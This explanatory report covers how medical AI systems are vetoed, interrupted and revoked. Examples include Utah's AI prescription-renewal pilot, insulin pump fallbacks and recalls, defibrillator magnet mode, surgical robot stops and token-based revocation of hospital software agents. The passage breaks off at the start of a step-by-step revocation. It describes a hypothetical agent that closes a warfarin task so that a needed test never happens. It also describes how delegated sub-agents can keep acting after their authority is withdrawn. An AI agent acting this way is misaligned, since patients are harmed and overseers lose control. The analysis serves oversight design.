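# Stopping a medical AI system: vetoes and revocable authority in clinical care

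## What is a veto over a medical AI system, and who can hold one?

Medical AI systems are computer programs that learn from data and help with diagnosis, treatment or the related administrative work. Most of them advise clinicians, such as by marking a suspicious spot on a scan or suggesting a dose, and the clinician decides what to do. Some also act by adjusting the flow of a drug, placing an order or renewing a prescription. A veto over such a system is the power to block one of its actions before the action takes effect. Halting a system in the middle of a task and withdrawing its permission to act at all are separate powers. Different people may hold these three powers.

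Suppose a patient in Utah takes lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, and has no refills left. Ordinarily the pharmacy contacts the doctor's office, which can take 24 to 72 hours according to *Pharmacy Staff Scripts*, written by the company Doctronic for pharmacy workers. In a state-approved pilot, Doctronic's software can renew the prescription instead. The patient scans a QR code and pays $4. *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (Drug Topics, 2026) reports that the software then checks a photograph of the old prescription label and carries out a medical assessment. If the software approves the request, the renewal usually reaches the pharmacy within a few minutes.

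Suppose a blood test last month showed that this patient's potassium was too high. Lisinopril can raise potassium, so the result is a reason to reconsider the drug. Who could stop the renewal?

The patient could stop the renewal by dropping the request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the contract for the pilot, requires Doctronic to disclose that the patient is dealing with generative AI, and the patient must acknowledge this before going on. But few patients know what potassium has to do with lisinopril. The software could decline the request or pass the case to a physician (escalation) if it had the test result, but it may not have it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state was still considering in May 2026 whether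 to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. A Doctronic physician could also stop the renewal, at least in the first phase, when a physician had to review each of the first 250 requests before anything went to a pharmacy.

The renewal then reaches a pharmacist. AI renewals are labeled as such, and pharmacists may escalate any of them to a Doctronic physician, according to the pharmacy-benefit company Healthesystems. A pharmacist knows what other medicines the pharmacy has dispensed and, unlike the software, can measure the patient's blood pressure, but usually can't see blood test results. The patient's regular doctor has those results. But that doctor would not know about the renewal without looking for it, David Nau, a professor of pharmacy administration, told Drug Topics.

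### Veto, interruption, revocation, override

People use the word "stop" for several things that happen at different moments and need different machinery.

A veto blocks one proposed action before it takes effect. It requires a delay between when the software chooses an action and when the action reaches the patient, and someone who can see the proposal and refuse it during that delay. The first phase of the Utah pilot had such a delay because each renewal waited for a physician. A pharmacist who holds a doubtful prescription at the counter is also using a veto, since the renewal doesn't affect the patient until they have the tablets.

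Interruption comes later, halting an action or treatment that the system has already begun. It requires a way to stop something in progress, such as a stop button on an infusion pump, a cancellation message, or a phone call to a patient who has already gone home with 90 days of lisinopril. It must also leave the patient in a safe state. Some treatments are more dangerous half-finished than complete, and suddenly stopping a blood-pressure drug can create a new problem for the patient.

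Revocation withdraws the system's permission to act, for one patient, one task or altogether, until someone restores it. This requires a record of permissions that the AI system cannot edit and that another component checks before each action. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes four permission states: delegated execution, restricted execution, recommendation only, and human control. Revocation can therefore be partial. For example, a hospital could stop the software from sending prescription renewals but still let it recommend them. Revocation does not affect prescriptions that have already been sent, so someone has to track those down separately.

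An override is a clinician's decision that goes against an AI output. When the software only advises, a veto consists entirely of overriding it, which requires no special mechanism. For example, a doctor who disagrees with a suggestion to double a dose leaves the dose unchanged.

### From advising to acting

An AI agent (a program that carries out a task over several steps with little supervision) goes ahead with an action even if a busy doctor never looks at what it is doing, whereas a recommendation that the doctor never looks at has no effect on the patient. Stopping an agent therefore depends on somebody noticing in time, having the authority to intervene and having a control that works.

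*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, treats drafting orders for a clinician to approve as a different degree of agency from placing them. It recommends putting human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions, because a check at the very end may exist in name only. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) similarly argue that control over robots and other machines that touch patients has to sit where intervention can still change the outcome. Utah's AI office seems to agree, at least in a draft bill of November 2026. The draft would not count an arrangement as meaningful review if the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

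AI systems that handle paperwork also need a veto. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for academic medical centers, gives the example of an agent that handles prior authorization, the insurer's approval that some treatments need in advance. The agent interprets clinical data, matches them to the insurer's criteria and submits the result without a clinician reviewing the specific case. Any error is already in an outside system by the time someone looks. The guide treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the variable that matters for safety, and that delay grows with autonomy.

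There is also a case for the new default, because treatment can stop unintentionally when a doctor's office doesn't answer the phone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page lists better refill continuity and a lighter workload for clinicians among the pilot's hoped-for benefits. A rule that makes every renewal wait for a human will prevent some bad renewals but delay many good ones, and whether the rule is worthwhile depends on the drug.

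### Five levels of autonomy

Since so much turns on whether a person approves each case, it helps to have names for the possible arrangements. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article of November 24 in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, propose a gradient of five levels. Applied to high blood pressure, the levels look like this:

- A0, informational support. The software gathers the patient's recent readings into one chart.
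- A1, advisory decision support. It recommends a higher dose of lisinopril, and the doctor writes the order or doesn't.
- A2, human-confirmed execution. It fills in the renewal order, which waits until a clinician approves it for this patient.
- A3, bounded delegated action. It sends renewals on its own within fixed limits, for example only drugs on a list and never a new dose.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management. It follows home readings for months and changes drugs, doses and its own plan as the results come in.

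Two of the steps between levels matter most for a veto. The first, from A1 to A2, crosses what Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary. Below this boundary, a human has to turn the software's words or pictures into an order, while above it the software produces an order that runs after a single approval. That approval must therefore be explicit, informed and specific to the case. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) includes a biomedical engineering professor's account of a real system of this kind, an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, the implants that treat some movement disorders. It cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician still reviews the settings before they change.

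The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. At A2, an order cannot proceed without approval, so a veto is built in. From A3 onward, the system acts without anyone approving the individual case at the time. Someone approved the arrangement beforehand, perhaps months earlier, and that approval covers every patient who fits the limits, so any veto over individual cases has to be added.

Each level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. By these definitions, Doctronic's renewals were at A2 for the first 250 requests and move to A3 in the later phases, when the software decides independently. A Doctronic physician remains the listed prescriber throughout, Nau told Drug Topics. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose splitting a single task in a similar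 way, with the AI acting alone on some patients' cases and only supporting the clinician on the rest.

The gradient is a proposal, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same system to the same level. They are most likely to disagree over the word "informed". If a clinician approves 200 of a system's orders an hour, the system is nominally at A2 but in practice close to A3. The levels also don't rank systems by danger. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, makes this point about its own simpler division into informing, recommending and executing, because the consequences depend on the task, the setting, how easily someone can reverse the action and what oversight is available. A system's level also doesn't determine whether a task should be delegated at all. *Enhancing Physician Resilience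 to Generative AI* addresses that question with a separate set of tiers, the strictest of which reserves high-stakes or potentially irreversible judgments for physicians.

### Who can hold a veto

At least eight kinds of holder are possible. What each one can actually stop varies with the software and the contract, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Holder | What the holder can see | What the holder can stop |
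|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | The patient's history, tests and goals; the AI's action only if the software reports it | An order awaiting approval; a running treatment; further AI action on that patient, where the software allows it |
| Nurse | The patient and the equipment at the bedside | A dose about to go in; a running infusion; anything else by calling the prescriber |
| Pharmacist | The prescription and the other medicines on file | The dispensing of that prescription |
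| Patient | Symptoms, what they really take, and whatever the service discloses | The request; their own use of the drug or the service |
| Monitor (a separate program or device that watches the AI) | The data feeds that it receives, around the clock | Actions that break its rules, if the hospital has given it that power |
| Hospital | Logs and incidents across all its patients | The tool, on one ward or everywhere |
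| Manufacturer | The software's workings and its record across customers | A feature or version, for all customers at once |
| Regulator | Reports, complaints and audits, often weeks later | The legal permission to operate |

The holders near the top of the table see one patient at a time, and can sometimes block an action before it happens. Hospitals, manufacturers and regulators see patterns across patients, usually after the actions have taken effect, and they mainly act by revoking the system's authority. For instance, Doctronic's monthly reports to the state must give the number of renewals that the software accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with it in the cases they reviewed. The state could learn from these figures that the software is too lenient with lisinopril, but too late to help the patient with high potassium.

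A monitor can detect when a required action never happens, which human holders of a veto tend to miss. Liu and Liu describe a hypothetical traveler on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests. An agent reschedules the test, continues the approved dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step may be defensible, and a clinician asked to approve them one at a time might well approve them all. But closing the task may remove the only reminder, so the test never takes place, and there was no single action to veto. Liu and Liu want a supervisory program outside the agent to track such duties and detect when one is overdue, even if the agent is doing nothing.

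A body can want a medical AI system stopped without holding a veto over it. Utah's medical board wants the Doctronic pilot halted, as Constantin reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026), but the board is not a party to the agreement. The state's AI office is a party, and either it or Doctronic may terminate the agreement at any time and for any reason. Termination removes the company's protection from the rules that the state had relaxed, but someone at Doctronic still has to turn the software off. The federal Food and Drug Administration might also hold a veto, but it has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

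Among individuals, too, one person may have the legal authority to intervene while another has the practical ability. The patient's regular doctor has the authority to change the lisinopril prescription but can't access Doctronic's controls, which an engineer at the company may be able to use without being authorized to make clinical decisions. For this reason, the nursing review recommends that institutions identify, for each function they hand to an AI system, who approves or rejects an output, who can interrupt or override an action, and who must escalate.

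### Does any medical AI act alone?

People who work with medical AI systems do not agree on what "agentic" means. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, including developers, staff who fit AI into clinical work, and clinicians who use it. Each interview began by asking for the participant's own definition of an "agentic" system. Developers listed abilities such as planning, memory, breaking a problem into parts and using other software. Participants on the clinical side used the word more narrowly, for something closer to automating a workflow with concrete steps. Some participants placed agency on a spectrum. One would not apply the label to most current products because they are good at only one task, and a professor of medicine called it "kind of a buzzword."

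The researchers argue that loose definitions let each group place responsibility elsewhere. The developer can say it built only a tool, the hospital can say it relied on the vendor's promises, and the clinician is left with the blame. Loose definitions also affect vetoes, because a hospital that thinks of a product as a tool has little reason to plan how to revoke its authority.

The participants agreed more closely about autonomy. Nearly all said current systems need ongoing human oversight, one described them as "0% autonomous," and the study concludes that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical care. That conclusion rests on reports from 20 people, mostly from academic medical centers, technology companies and research institutions. Patients, hospital administrators and regulators, who hold several of the vetoes in the table, were underrepresented. The conclusion also depends on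 what the participants had in mind, since insulin pumps that adjust their own dosing had been on the market for years by then.

Part of the finding is now out of date. Utah signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, while the interviews were still under way, and announced it on January 6, 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the state's pilots also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. A US state has now allowed software to renew a prescription without a doctor deciding the case, which is delegated action in the sense of A3. This is still far from full autonomy, because Doctronic's software may only extend a treatment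 that a clinician has already chosen, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and may not change it or start a new one. One participant doubted that anyone would ever want an agent to handle everything from diagnosis to prescription, and the Doctronic pilot does not contradict that.

In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an October 2026 study, physicians and nurses described a shift from consulting AI tools to delegating parts of the workflow to them, before the interviewers had drawn that distinction. Officials are still working out how to distinguish assistive from autonomous systems. Undated slides on a State of Utah website list "Defining autonomous AI vs assistive AI" among the regulatory gaps, and the state's November draft proposes to sort systems by what they do before a clinician decides.

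## How do devices that already treat patients automatically hand control back, and how fast must they do it?

Insulin pumps, pacemakers and some anesthesia machines change a patient's treatment many times an hour. No clinician could approve each change, so designers have to plan for when automatic control ends. Usually, the device triggers an alarm and switches to a fallback mode, a simpler, predefined way of running that keeps some treatment going while a person takes over. How fast the handover must be depends on how soon the patient would come to harm. If a surgical instrument is moving toward an artery, there may be only a quarter of a second to respond. When a pump stops giving insulin, there are usually hours, though even that may be too short if the patient is asleep.

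### How a closed-loop device works

The main American text on these devices is *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a guidance document for manufacturers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It describes three working parts. A sensor measures something in the patient's body, such as glucose or blood pressure. A control algorithm compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a pump or a gas valve, delivers the correction. The sensor then measures the body's response, and the cycle repeats. Besides insulin pumps, the FDA's examples include ventilators that change the oxygen supply as blood oxygen changes and machines that warm or cool a patient to a set temperature.

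The simplest control algorithm switches something on or off, as a thermostat does. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, describes two refinements. A proportional controller makes a bigger correction when the error is bigger, and an integral controller also takes account of how long the error has lasted. A simplified insulin pump that combined the two would work like this:

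extra insulin per hour = (a × error) + (b × error added up over time)

Suppose the glucose target is 110 mg/dL (milligrams per deciliter of blood) and the sensor reads 190, so the error is 80. If a is 0.01, the first term adds 0.8 units of insulin an hour. If the reading stays at 190 for two hours and b is 0.005, the second term adds another 0.8 units an hour. These settings are invented, and commercial pumps use more elaborate calculations, but they all share a danger. Insulin takes time to work, so the reading can stay high even when the body already holds enough insulin to bring it down. A controller that uses only the reading will keep adding more. To be safe, the controller and any person who takes over from it must account for the insulin already delivered.

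The controller may be an equation, a table of rules taken from clinical guidelines, or a model trained by machine learning. For machine-learning controllers, the FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends that manufacturers describe the model, how they trained it and which patients the training data came from. The FDA makes no specific recommendations on how to design these controllers.

### Ending automatic control safely

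In the FDA's guidance, entrance criteria are the information that a device must have about the patient, itself and its surroundings before it may begin automatic control. The guidance defines exit criteria as the information that the device gives the user when an automatic mode is ending, such as the patient's condition and the dose delivered so far. Elsewhere it also uses the term for the rules for when a device changes mode. A device needs both the rules and the information, because even when it stops at the right time, the nurse taking over needs to know what it was doing.

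A device that detects a fault switches to a fallback mode. In an FDA example, a sensor comes loose on a device that delivers a drug automatically. The device alerts the user and keeps giving the drug at a predetermined rate, without feedback. To intervene, the user needs to know how much drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter what they gave in the meantime. Otherwise it would calculate its dose limits without counting those doses.

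The fallback must not hinder the user from taking over, and its design should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. If a device's instructions rely on the user to recognize a danger and step in, the FDA also recommends that the manufacturer supply test results showing that this reliance is an adequate safeguard. By that standard, a manufacturer that counts a stop button as protection would need to show that users press it in time.

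Dose limits set in advance prevent some doses that a clinician would otherwise have to veto, even when nobody is watching. The FDA suggests upper and lower limits on the delivered dose, a limit on how fast it may change and a limit on the total over time. The total should include any drug the body has received but not yet responded to. As an example of a lower limit, a machine that mixes oxygen with anesthetic gas should never supply less than 21% oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air.

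Alarms are hard to design for closed-loop devices because the device can hide the change that would trigger one. If a patient is bleeding internally, a device may hold the blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, so the monitor shows a normal reading and no alarm sounds. Without the device, falling pressure would set off the alarm, or a nurse would notice that they kept having to raise the dose. The FDA therefore recommends that devices show how much they are delivering, with an alarm where necessary. They should also warn when they approach their limits, for instance when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected and the patient still hasn't reached the target.

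Several control loops may run on one patient at once. The FDA gives the example of a device that controls both blood pressure and depth of anesthesia. Anesthetics can lower blood pressure, so stopping one loop changes what the other has to correct for. A way of stopping a loop that is safe when it runs alone may therefore be unsafe when both are running.

### The person who takes over

A nurse who has watched a machine adjust a drip for six hours may know less about how the patient has been responding than one who adjusts it by hand every ten minutes. The FDA calls this loss of situational awareness. It also warns of automation bias and of complacency, by which it means checking the device less often because it seems reliable.

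Skills degrade more slowly, as people who no longer make a decision themselves gradually lose the ability to make it well. This weakens manual control, the last resort of most closed-loop devices. If a device fails once a year, the person taking over gets only that much practice. Failures also tend to happen when the patient is unusual or a sensor is broken, which is when the decision is hardest. The FDA suggests letting trainees experience complacency, failed warnings and failed automation in simulation. It also concedes that manufacturers can't always predict how people will misuse automation, and recommends that clinical studies record what users do when a fallback mode begins.

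Much of the guidance rests on an international standard, IEC 60601-1-10, whose current text dates from 2020. According to the Johner Institute, the standard requires manufacturers to specify how the control loop behaves in normal use and in the worst case, and to restrict its outputs where necessary. They must also analyze whatever might disturb the loop, keep logs, provide alarms if the device needs a fallback, and test the result. The FDA lists the standard's performance measures, which include response time, settling time (how long the reading takes to become steady) and overshoot (how far it goes past the target).

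The standard sets no requirements for particular types of device, so each manufacturer has to work out how long a handover may take based on the disease, the treatment and the user. Insulin pump manufacturers, for example, do this in different ways.

### What an insulin pump does when its sensor fails

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. A pump gives them a small background supply all day, called basal insulin, and larger doses, called boluses, for meals. In an automated system, a glucose sensor under the skin guides the pump. According to MiniMed's *SmartGuard technology* page, the company's 780G pump adjusts the background supply every five minutes and can also give correction doses every five minutes. The Omnipod 5 also adjusts every five minutes, according to its maker's guide for caregivers, based on the current glucose level and the level it predicts 60 minutes ahead.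 Omnipod still expects users to give their own boluses for meals. These adjustments are at least delegated action on Liu and Liu's gradient of autonomy, because nobody approves the individual doses.

Four things can end automatic mode on the 780G, according to MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature*. The user can turn off the automatic feature or the sensor. The mode may also end once the pump has run for four hours without using sensor readings, or once the user has suspended all insulin for four hours.

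If the sensor signal fails at 2 a.m., the pump switches to a fixed rate based on the insulin it has recently delivered, chosen to keep the risk of low blood sugar small. The screen counts down the time left at that rate. If readings haven't come back by 6 a.m., the pump enters manual mode and follows a schedule of background doses that the user has stored in it. The pump won't start automatic mode without this schedule, so it always has one to fall back on.

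Returning to automatic mode takes more effort than leaving it. The user must enter a new reading from a blood glucose meter, and no bolus can be in progress. If the pump has lost its record of the insulin still active in the body, for example after a complete reset, automatic mode cannot resume for five hours. The delay is inconvenient, but a pump using a wrong estimate of active insulin could easily deliver too much.

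Other pumps make different choices:

| Pump | What it does without sensor readings | How long this can last |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 770G | Runs at a fixed "safe basal" rate | 90 minutes, then automatic mode ends |
| MiniMed 780G | Runs at a fixed rate based on recent delivery | 4 hours, then manual mode begins |
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, gives no more than the user's stored schedule; after an hour, sounds an alarm and holds a steady rate | Until readings return or the user switches to manual mode |

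The figure for the 770G comes from Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode*. A longer limit means fewer interruptions at night, but the pump also doses for longer while the glucose level is unknown. The right limit depends on how cautious the fixed rate is and how likely the user is to wake up.

The pumps also differ in how easily someone can stop them. A caregiver can lock the 780G so that a child cannot give a bolus or change the settings, but the lock leaves the stop controls available. An Omnipod 5 user must switch from automatic to manual mode before pausing insulin. The user can also set the 780G to suspend all insulin and sound an alarm if nobody presses a button for a chosen number of hours. This protects a person who has passed out from low blood sugar, but it harms a person with high blood sugar who is sleeping late.

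### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures and unconsciousness, while too little causes high blood sugar and eventually ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Switching off an insulin pump is therefore unsafe, because pump users generally take no long-acting insulin and are soon left without any insulin.

Some Mobi insulin pumps were recalled in November 2026 after their maker, Tandem Diabetes, found that they can detect a blockage in the insulin supply that isn't there. The pump then suspends delivery until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts treatment. By October 28, 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a summary of the agency's notice. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

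The false alarms may not have caused every injury in the count, and the injury rate is unknown without the number of pumps in use. But a false alarm could clearly cause harm, because the pump stopped all insulin until a person restarted it. Stopping makes sense when the blockage is real, since the user has to replace the tubing or needle anyway, but after a false alarm it withholds insulin that the pump could still have delivered.

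Two other Tandem recalls involve the parts that raise alarms. The Mobi's software can wrongly detect a failure in a motor, apparently the one that makes the pump vibrate for alerts. MedTech Dive reports that the error stops insulin delivery and that Tandem had linked four serious injuries to it. In a second model, the t:slim X2, faulty speaker wiring can also stop insulin delivery, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice. HCAM's *FDA Alert*, a bulletin for nursing homes, reports 59 injuries and no deaths. Stopping a pump that can't warn anybody makes some sense, but the patient then loses treatment because of a fault in the alarm, whether real or falsely detected. The FDA's notice on the Mobi motor fault tells users to keep a backup method of insulin delivery ready, so the last fallback is in effect outside the device.

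Pumps also fail by continuing automatic dosing when they should stop. A defect in Tandem's Control-IQ+ software made pumps misjudge the glucose trend around a gap in sensor data when the reading at either end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL. They could then give too much or too little insulin, according to the FDA's recall record. The error arose when automatic control resumed after an interruption, so the rules for resuming automatic control matter as much as the rules for stopping it. In October 2025, a further recall covered 122,958 Tandem pumps that might give an unexpected correction bolus, according to PlainRecalls, a website that republishes FDA data. Making pumps stop more readily in response to such faults will produce more cases like the false blockages.

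### The magnet over a defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock if it detects a dangerously fast one. Electrical tools used in surgery can produce interference that the device wrongly detects as a fast rhythm, so it might shock a patient whose heart is beating normally. To prevent this, a clinician can suspend the shocks by holding a magnet over the implant.

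The mechanism is a magnet-sensitive switch inside the implant. *Impact of magnetic fields from tablets, laptops, smartphones, and household/leisure magnets* explains that in this "magnet mode" a defibrillator stops detecting fast rhythms but keeps pacing the heart as before. A pacemaker instead paces at a fixed rate, regardless of the heart's own beats. This is a full fallback mode, though the paced and natural rhythms can compete and occasionally set off an abnormal one.

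A magnet is a practical way to stop an implanted defibrillator from delivering shocks. It works through the skin, needs no password or equipment from the manufacturer, and leaves pacing on. On most models the shocks become available again when the magnet is removed, so nobody has to remember to turn them back on. But the magnet also suspends the patient's protection, so while it is in place the clinical team must watch the heart rhythm and keep an external defibrillator within reach.

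Any sufficiently strong magnet will trigger the switch, because it has no means of identifying who is using it. Apple's iPhone 12 series, introduced in 2020, has a ring of magnets for wireless charging. *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators*, a review, describes a study of 164 patients with implants from all the major manufacturers. Holding an iPhone 12 close to the implant caused clinically significant interference in 18.3% of them. Earlier tests had found no such effect with the iPhone 6, or with the iPhone XS when tested outside the body.

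However, the phone practically had to touch the skin to trigger magnet mode; the mean maximum distance was 0.8 mm. In *Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Magnetic Interference by the iPhone 12*, Patel, Whitler and colleagues (2022) tested a more ordinary situation by putting the phone over the clothes of 17 patients with defibrillators, and it did not interrupt treatment in any of them.

The two results are compatible because clothing, or the small gap it creates, probably reduces the phone's effect. If the phone affected 18.3% of patients through clothing too, there would be only about a 3% chance of seeing no effect in any of 17 patients. But 17 patients are too few to rule out a rate as high as about 16%. The larger study was also an experiment, not a record of patients who came to harm. A phone seems to pose a small risk in a shirt pocket and a larger one on bare skin over the implant.

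Such magnets are also found in electronic cigarettes, magnetic wristbands and phone covers, according to *Magnetic field interactions of smartwatches and portable electronic devices with CIEDs*, which notes that makers of cheap accessories may not know about the danger. The FDA's closed-loop guidance advises that active implants may need safeguards beyond those it describes. One obvious safeguard is to make the switch harder to operate, for example by requiring a code, but this would remove the ease of use that makes the magnet valuable in an emergency, when a surgeon with an unfamiliar patient may have no time to find the code.

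### Emergency stops on surgical robots

Most surgical robots in use today are remote-controlled: a surgeon sits at a console, and the robot's arms copy the surgeon's hand movements. An emergency stop halts the arms. Industrial machinery engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine: cutting the power at once, braking under control and then cutting the power, and braking under control but leaving the power on so that the machine holds its position.

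For a robot with instruments inside a patient, cutting the power may be the worst of these. An unpowered arm without brakes can sag under its own weight and drag whatever it is holding. Even an arm that stays still may be in the wrong place. A good stop handles movement, grip and energy separately. If a clamp is closing off a bleeding artery, it should stay closed. If an instrument is cutting tissue with heat, the heat should go off immediately, but the tip should stay where it is until someone can withdraw it safely.

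Stopping the robot also leaves the operation unfinished. The patient is under anesthesia, perhaps with a vessel half cut, and the surgical team needs a way to release the instruments by hand and finish without the robot. A stop button provides only part of a safe state unless the hospital also has the people, tools and practice to do this.

A surgeon controlling a robot from a console normally notices a bad movement at once because it doesn't match their own hand movements. In July 2025, a team led by Johns Hopkins University researchers reported a robot that clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders, outside the body, without human intervention. Someone supervising such a robot would not have their own hand movements to compare, so they would have to recognize from the camera image alone that a movement was wrong, and then react.

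### How fast is fast enough?

The pump, the implant and the robot all face one condition. Counting from the moment an action goes wrong, a stop prevents the harm if

time to detect + time to decide + time to actuate + time the effect persists < time to harm

Detection is the time until a person or monitor notices the problem. Deciding means choosing to stop. Actuation is the time from pressing the stop button until the motor stops. Persistence is how long the action continues to affect the patient afterward. Time to harm is how long the patient could tolerate the error before being injured.

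If a robot's instrument is moving at 20 mm per second toward an artery 5 mm away, it will reach the artery in a quarter of a second. A person who needs half a second to react will press the stop button too late, even if the arm then stops instantly.

Real arms don't stop instantly. An arm that slows by 200 mm per second every second needs another 1 mm to come to rest from that speed, which makes 11 mm in all. In general the tool must satisfy

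(speed × reaction time) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) < distance to the artery

With a half-second reaction and an artery 5 mm away, the highest safe speed is about 9.5 mm per second, less than half the original speed. The alternative is an automatic guard that stops the tool without waiting for a person. If it reacted in a twentieth of a second, the tool would travel 1 mm before braking and 2 mm altogether, which is safe at full speed provided that the guard recognizes the artery. These figures are illustrative and treat persistence as zero, which is reasonable for movement but not for heat, because hot tissue keeps cooking for a moment after the current stops.

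Insulin presents the opposite problem. Suppose a pump gives a large, unnecessary bolus at 2 a.m. An alarm wakes the user after 30 minutes, and the user takes another five to understand what has happened and suspend the pump. The pump stops almost at once, but the insulin already under the skin keeps acting. As a rough guide to how long, MiniMed says the 780G's software checks each meal bolus for the risk of low blood sugar over the next four hours. Adding the 35 minutes it took to suspend the pump gives 4 hours 35 minutes. If the user's glucose would become dangerously low after two hours, well within that period, suspending the pump would not prevent it.

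The stop button would fail even if the user reacted instantly, because insulin already delivered keeps acting for longer than it takes to cause harm, and no improvement to the button can fix that. Eating sugar helps because it counteracts the insulin. Suspending the pump helps only a little, by withholding the background dose as well.

The condition is somewhat too strict for drugs. It assumes the effect lasts at full strength until the end, but insulin's effect builds up and then fades. Four hours is also the length of a forecast, not a measurement of how long a dose acts in a given person. A small enough dose does no harm however long it lasts, so its time to harm is effectively infinite. Dose limits rely on this. An automated pump makes many small adjustments, and if the limit counts the insulin still active in the body, a wrong adjustment can be tolerable even though nobody can undo it.

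When a pump stops mistakenly because of a false blockage, someone or something must restart it in time. Most of the delay comes from detecting the mistake and deciding to restart. A user who is awake may restart the pump within minutes, with hours to spare. A user who sleeps through the alarm from midnight to 7 a.m. has gone seven hours without insulin, and restarted insulin needs time to work. An automatic second test of the line after a few minutes might restore delivery sooner, but not if the same faulty sensor gave the same result.

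Detection can also be slow when an alarm works as intended. In March 2026 Insulet, the maker of the Omnipod 5, told customers about pods that can tear and leak insulin. The pump cannot directly detect the leak. According to the FDA's recall record, its alert goes off when glucose stays high while automatic delivery is at its limit. By then the patient has been short of insulin for some time.

For the defibrillator, the condition separates deliberate from accidental use of the magnet. If a patient's heart goes into a lethal rhythm during surgery, the team sees it on a monitor within seconds and can use an external defibrillator or remove the magnet. The patient has a few minutes, which is normally enough. If a phone or magnetic wristband has suspended the shocks at home, nobody knows, and a patient who is alone may lose consciousness before anyone can restore them.

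If an action's effect lasts longer than the time to harm and nothing can counteract it, interrupting the action comes too late, and only a veto can prevent the harm. Before delivering a meal bolus, the 780G does something similar by reducing a dose it predicts would be too large. Orders that hospital software has already sent are often more like a bolus, which keeps acting after delivery, than a robot arm, which can be stopped partway through a movement.

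## How is an AI agent's authority withdrawn from hospital software?

Revoking a software agent involves more than stopping a single machine, such as a bedside infusion pump. An agent that renews prescriptions may hold permissions in several hospital systems, have messages waiting in a queue and have sent a prescription to a pharmacy in another town. All of these can remain after the program is closed, so most of the work is finding what the agent has already started and getting every other system to refuse its requests.

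### How an agent gets its powers

A language model only produces text, so an agent built on one can affect a patient only through other software that accepts its requests. The hospital gives the agent an account, as it would a new employee. The agent uses the account to obtain an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to each request as proof of permission. The token is tied to a list of permitted actions, such as reading blood test results or writing orders into the patient's record. The token expires after a set time, and the agent must then obtain another.

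Permission to write active orders into the record usually matters most, because nurses, pharmacists and other programs act on those orders.

An agent can also delegate part of its job to sub-agents. One might look up blood tests while another prepares prescriptions, each with its own token derived from the first agent's. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revoking single delegations, describes a sub-agent that gets its authority from both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. If the hospital revokes the scheduling agent, shutting down the shared sub-agent would halt legitimate billing work, but leaving it running might let it finish the scheduling work.

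How quickly a token stops working is a design choice. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes two options. Every system can check each token with a central service, which allows revocation at short notice but adds a network request to each action. Alternatively, tokens can expire after a few minutes, and a revoked agent cannot get a new one. If tokens last five minutes, an agent that renewed its token just before the revocation can keep acting for almost that long.

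The delay also grows with the depth of delegation. Suppose a sub-agent can renew its token for as long as its parent's token is valid. In the worst case it renews just before the parent's token runs out, so

longest delay = token lifetime × number of levels

With 15-minute tokens and one layer of sub-agents, a sub-agent could keep running for almost 30 minutes after the main agent's authority is withdrawn. A rule that no sub-agent's token may outlast its parent's would reduce this to 15 minutes. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another approach, a heartbeat credential, which limits how long a sub-agent can outlast its parent by requiring regular proof that the parent is still live. But a network failure can also interrupt the heartbeat, stopping the sub-agents for a reason unrelated to safety.

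### One revocation, step by step

Suppose a pharmacist finds that an agent has renewed lisinopril for several patients whose potassium is too high, and the hospital decides to revoke the agent altogether. A complete revocation has six steps:

1. Block new actions. The hospital marks the permission as withdrawn, somewhere the agent cannot edit, and stops issuing tokens under it.
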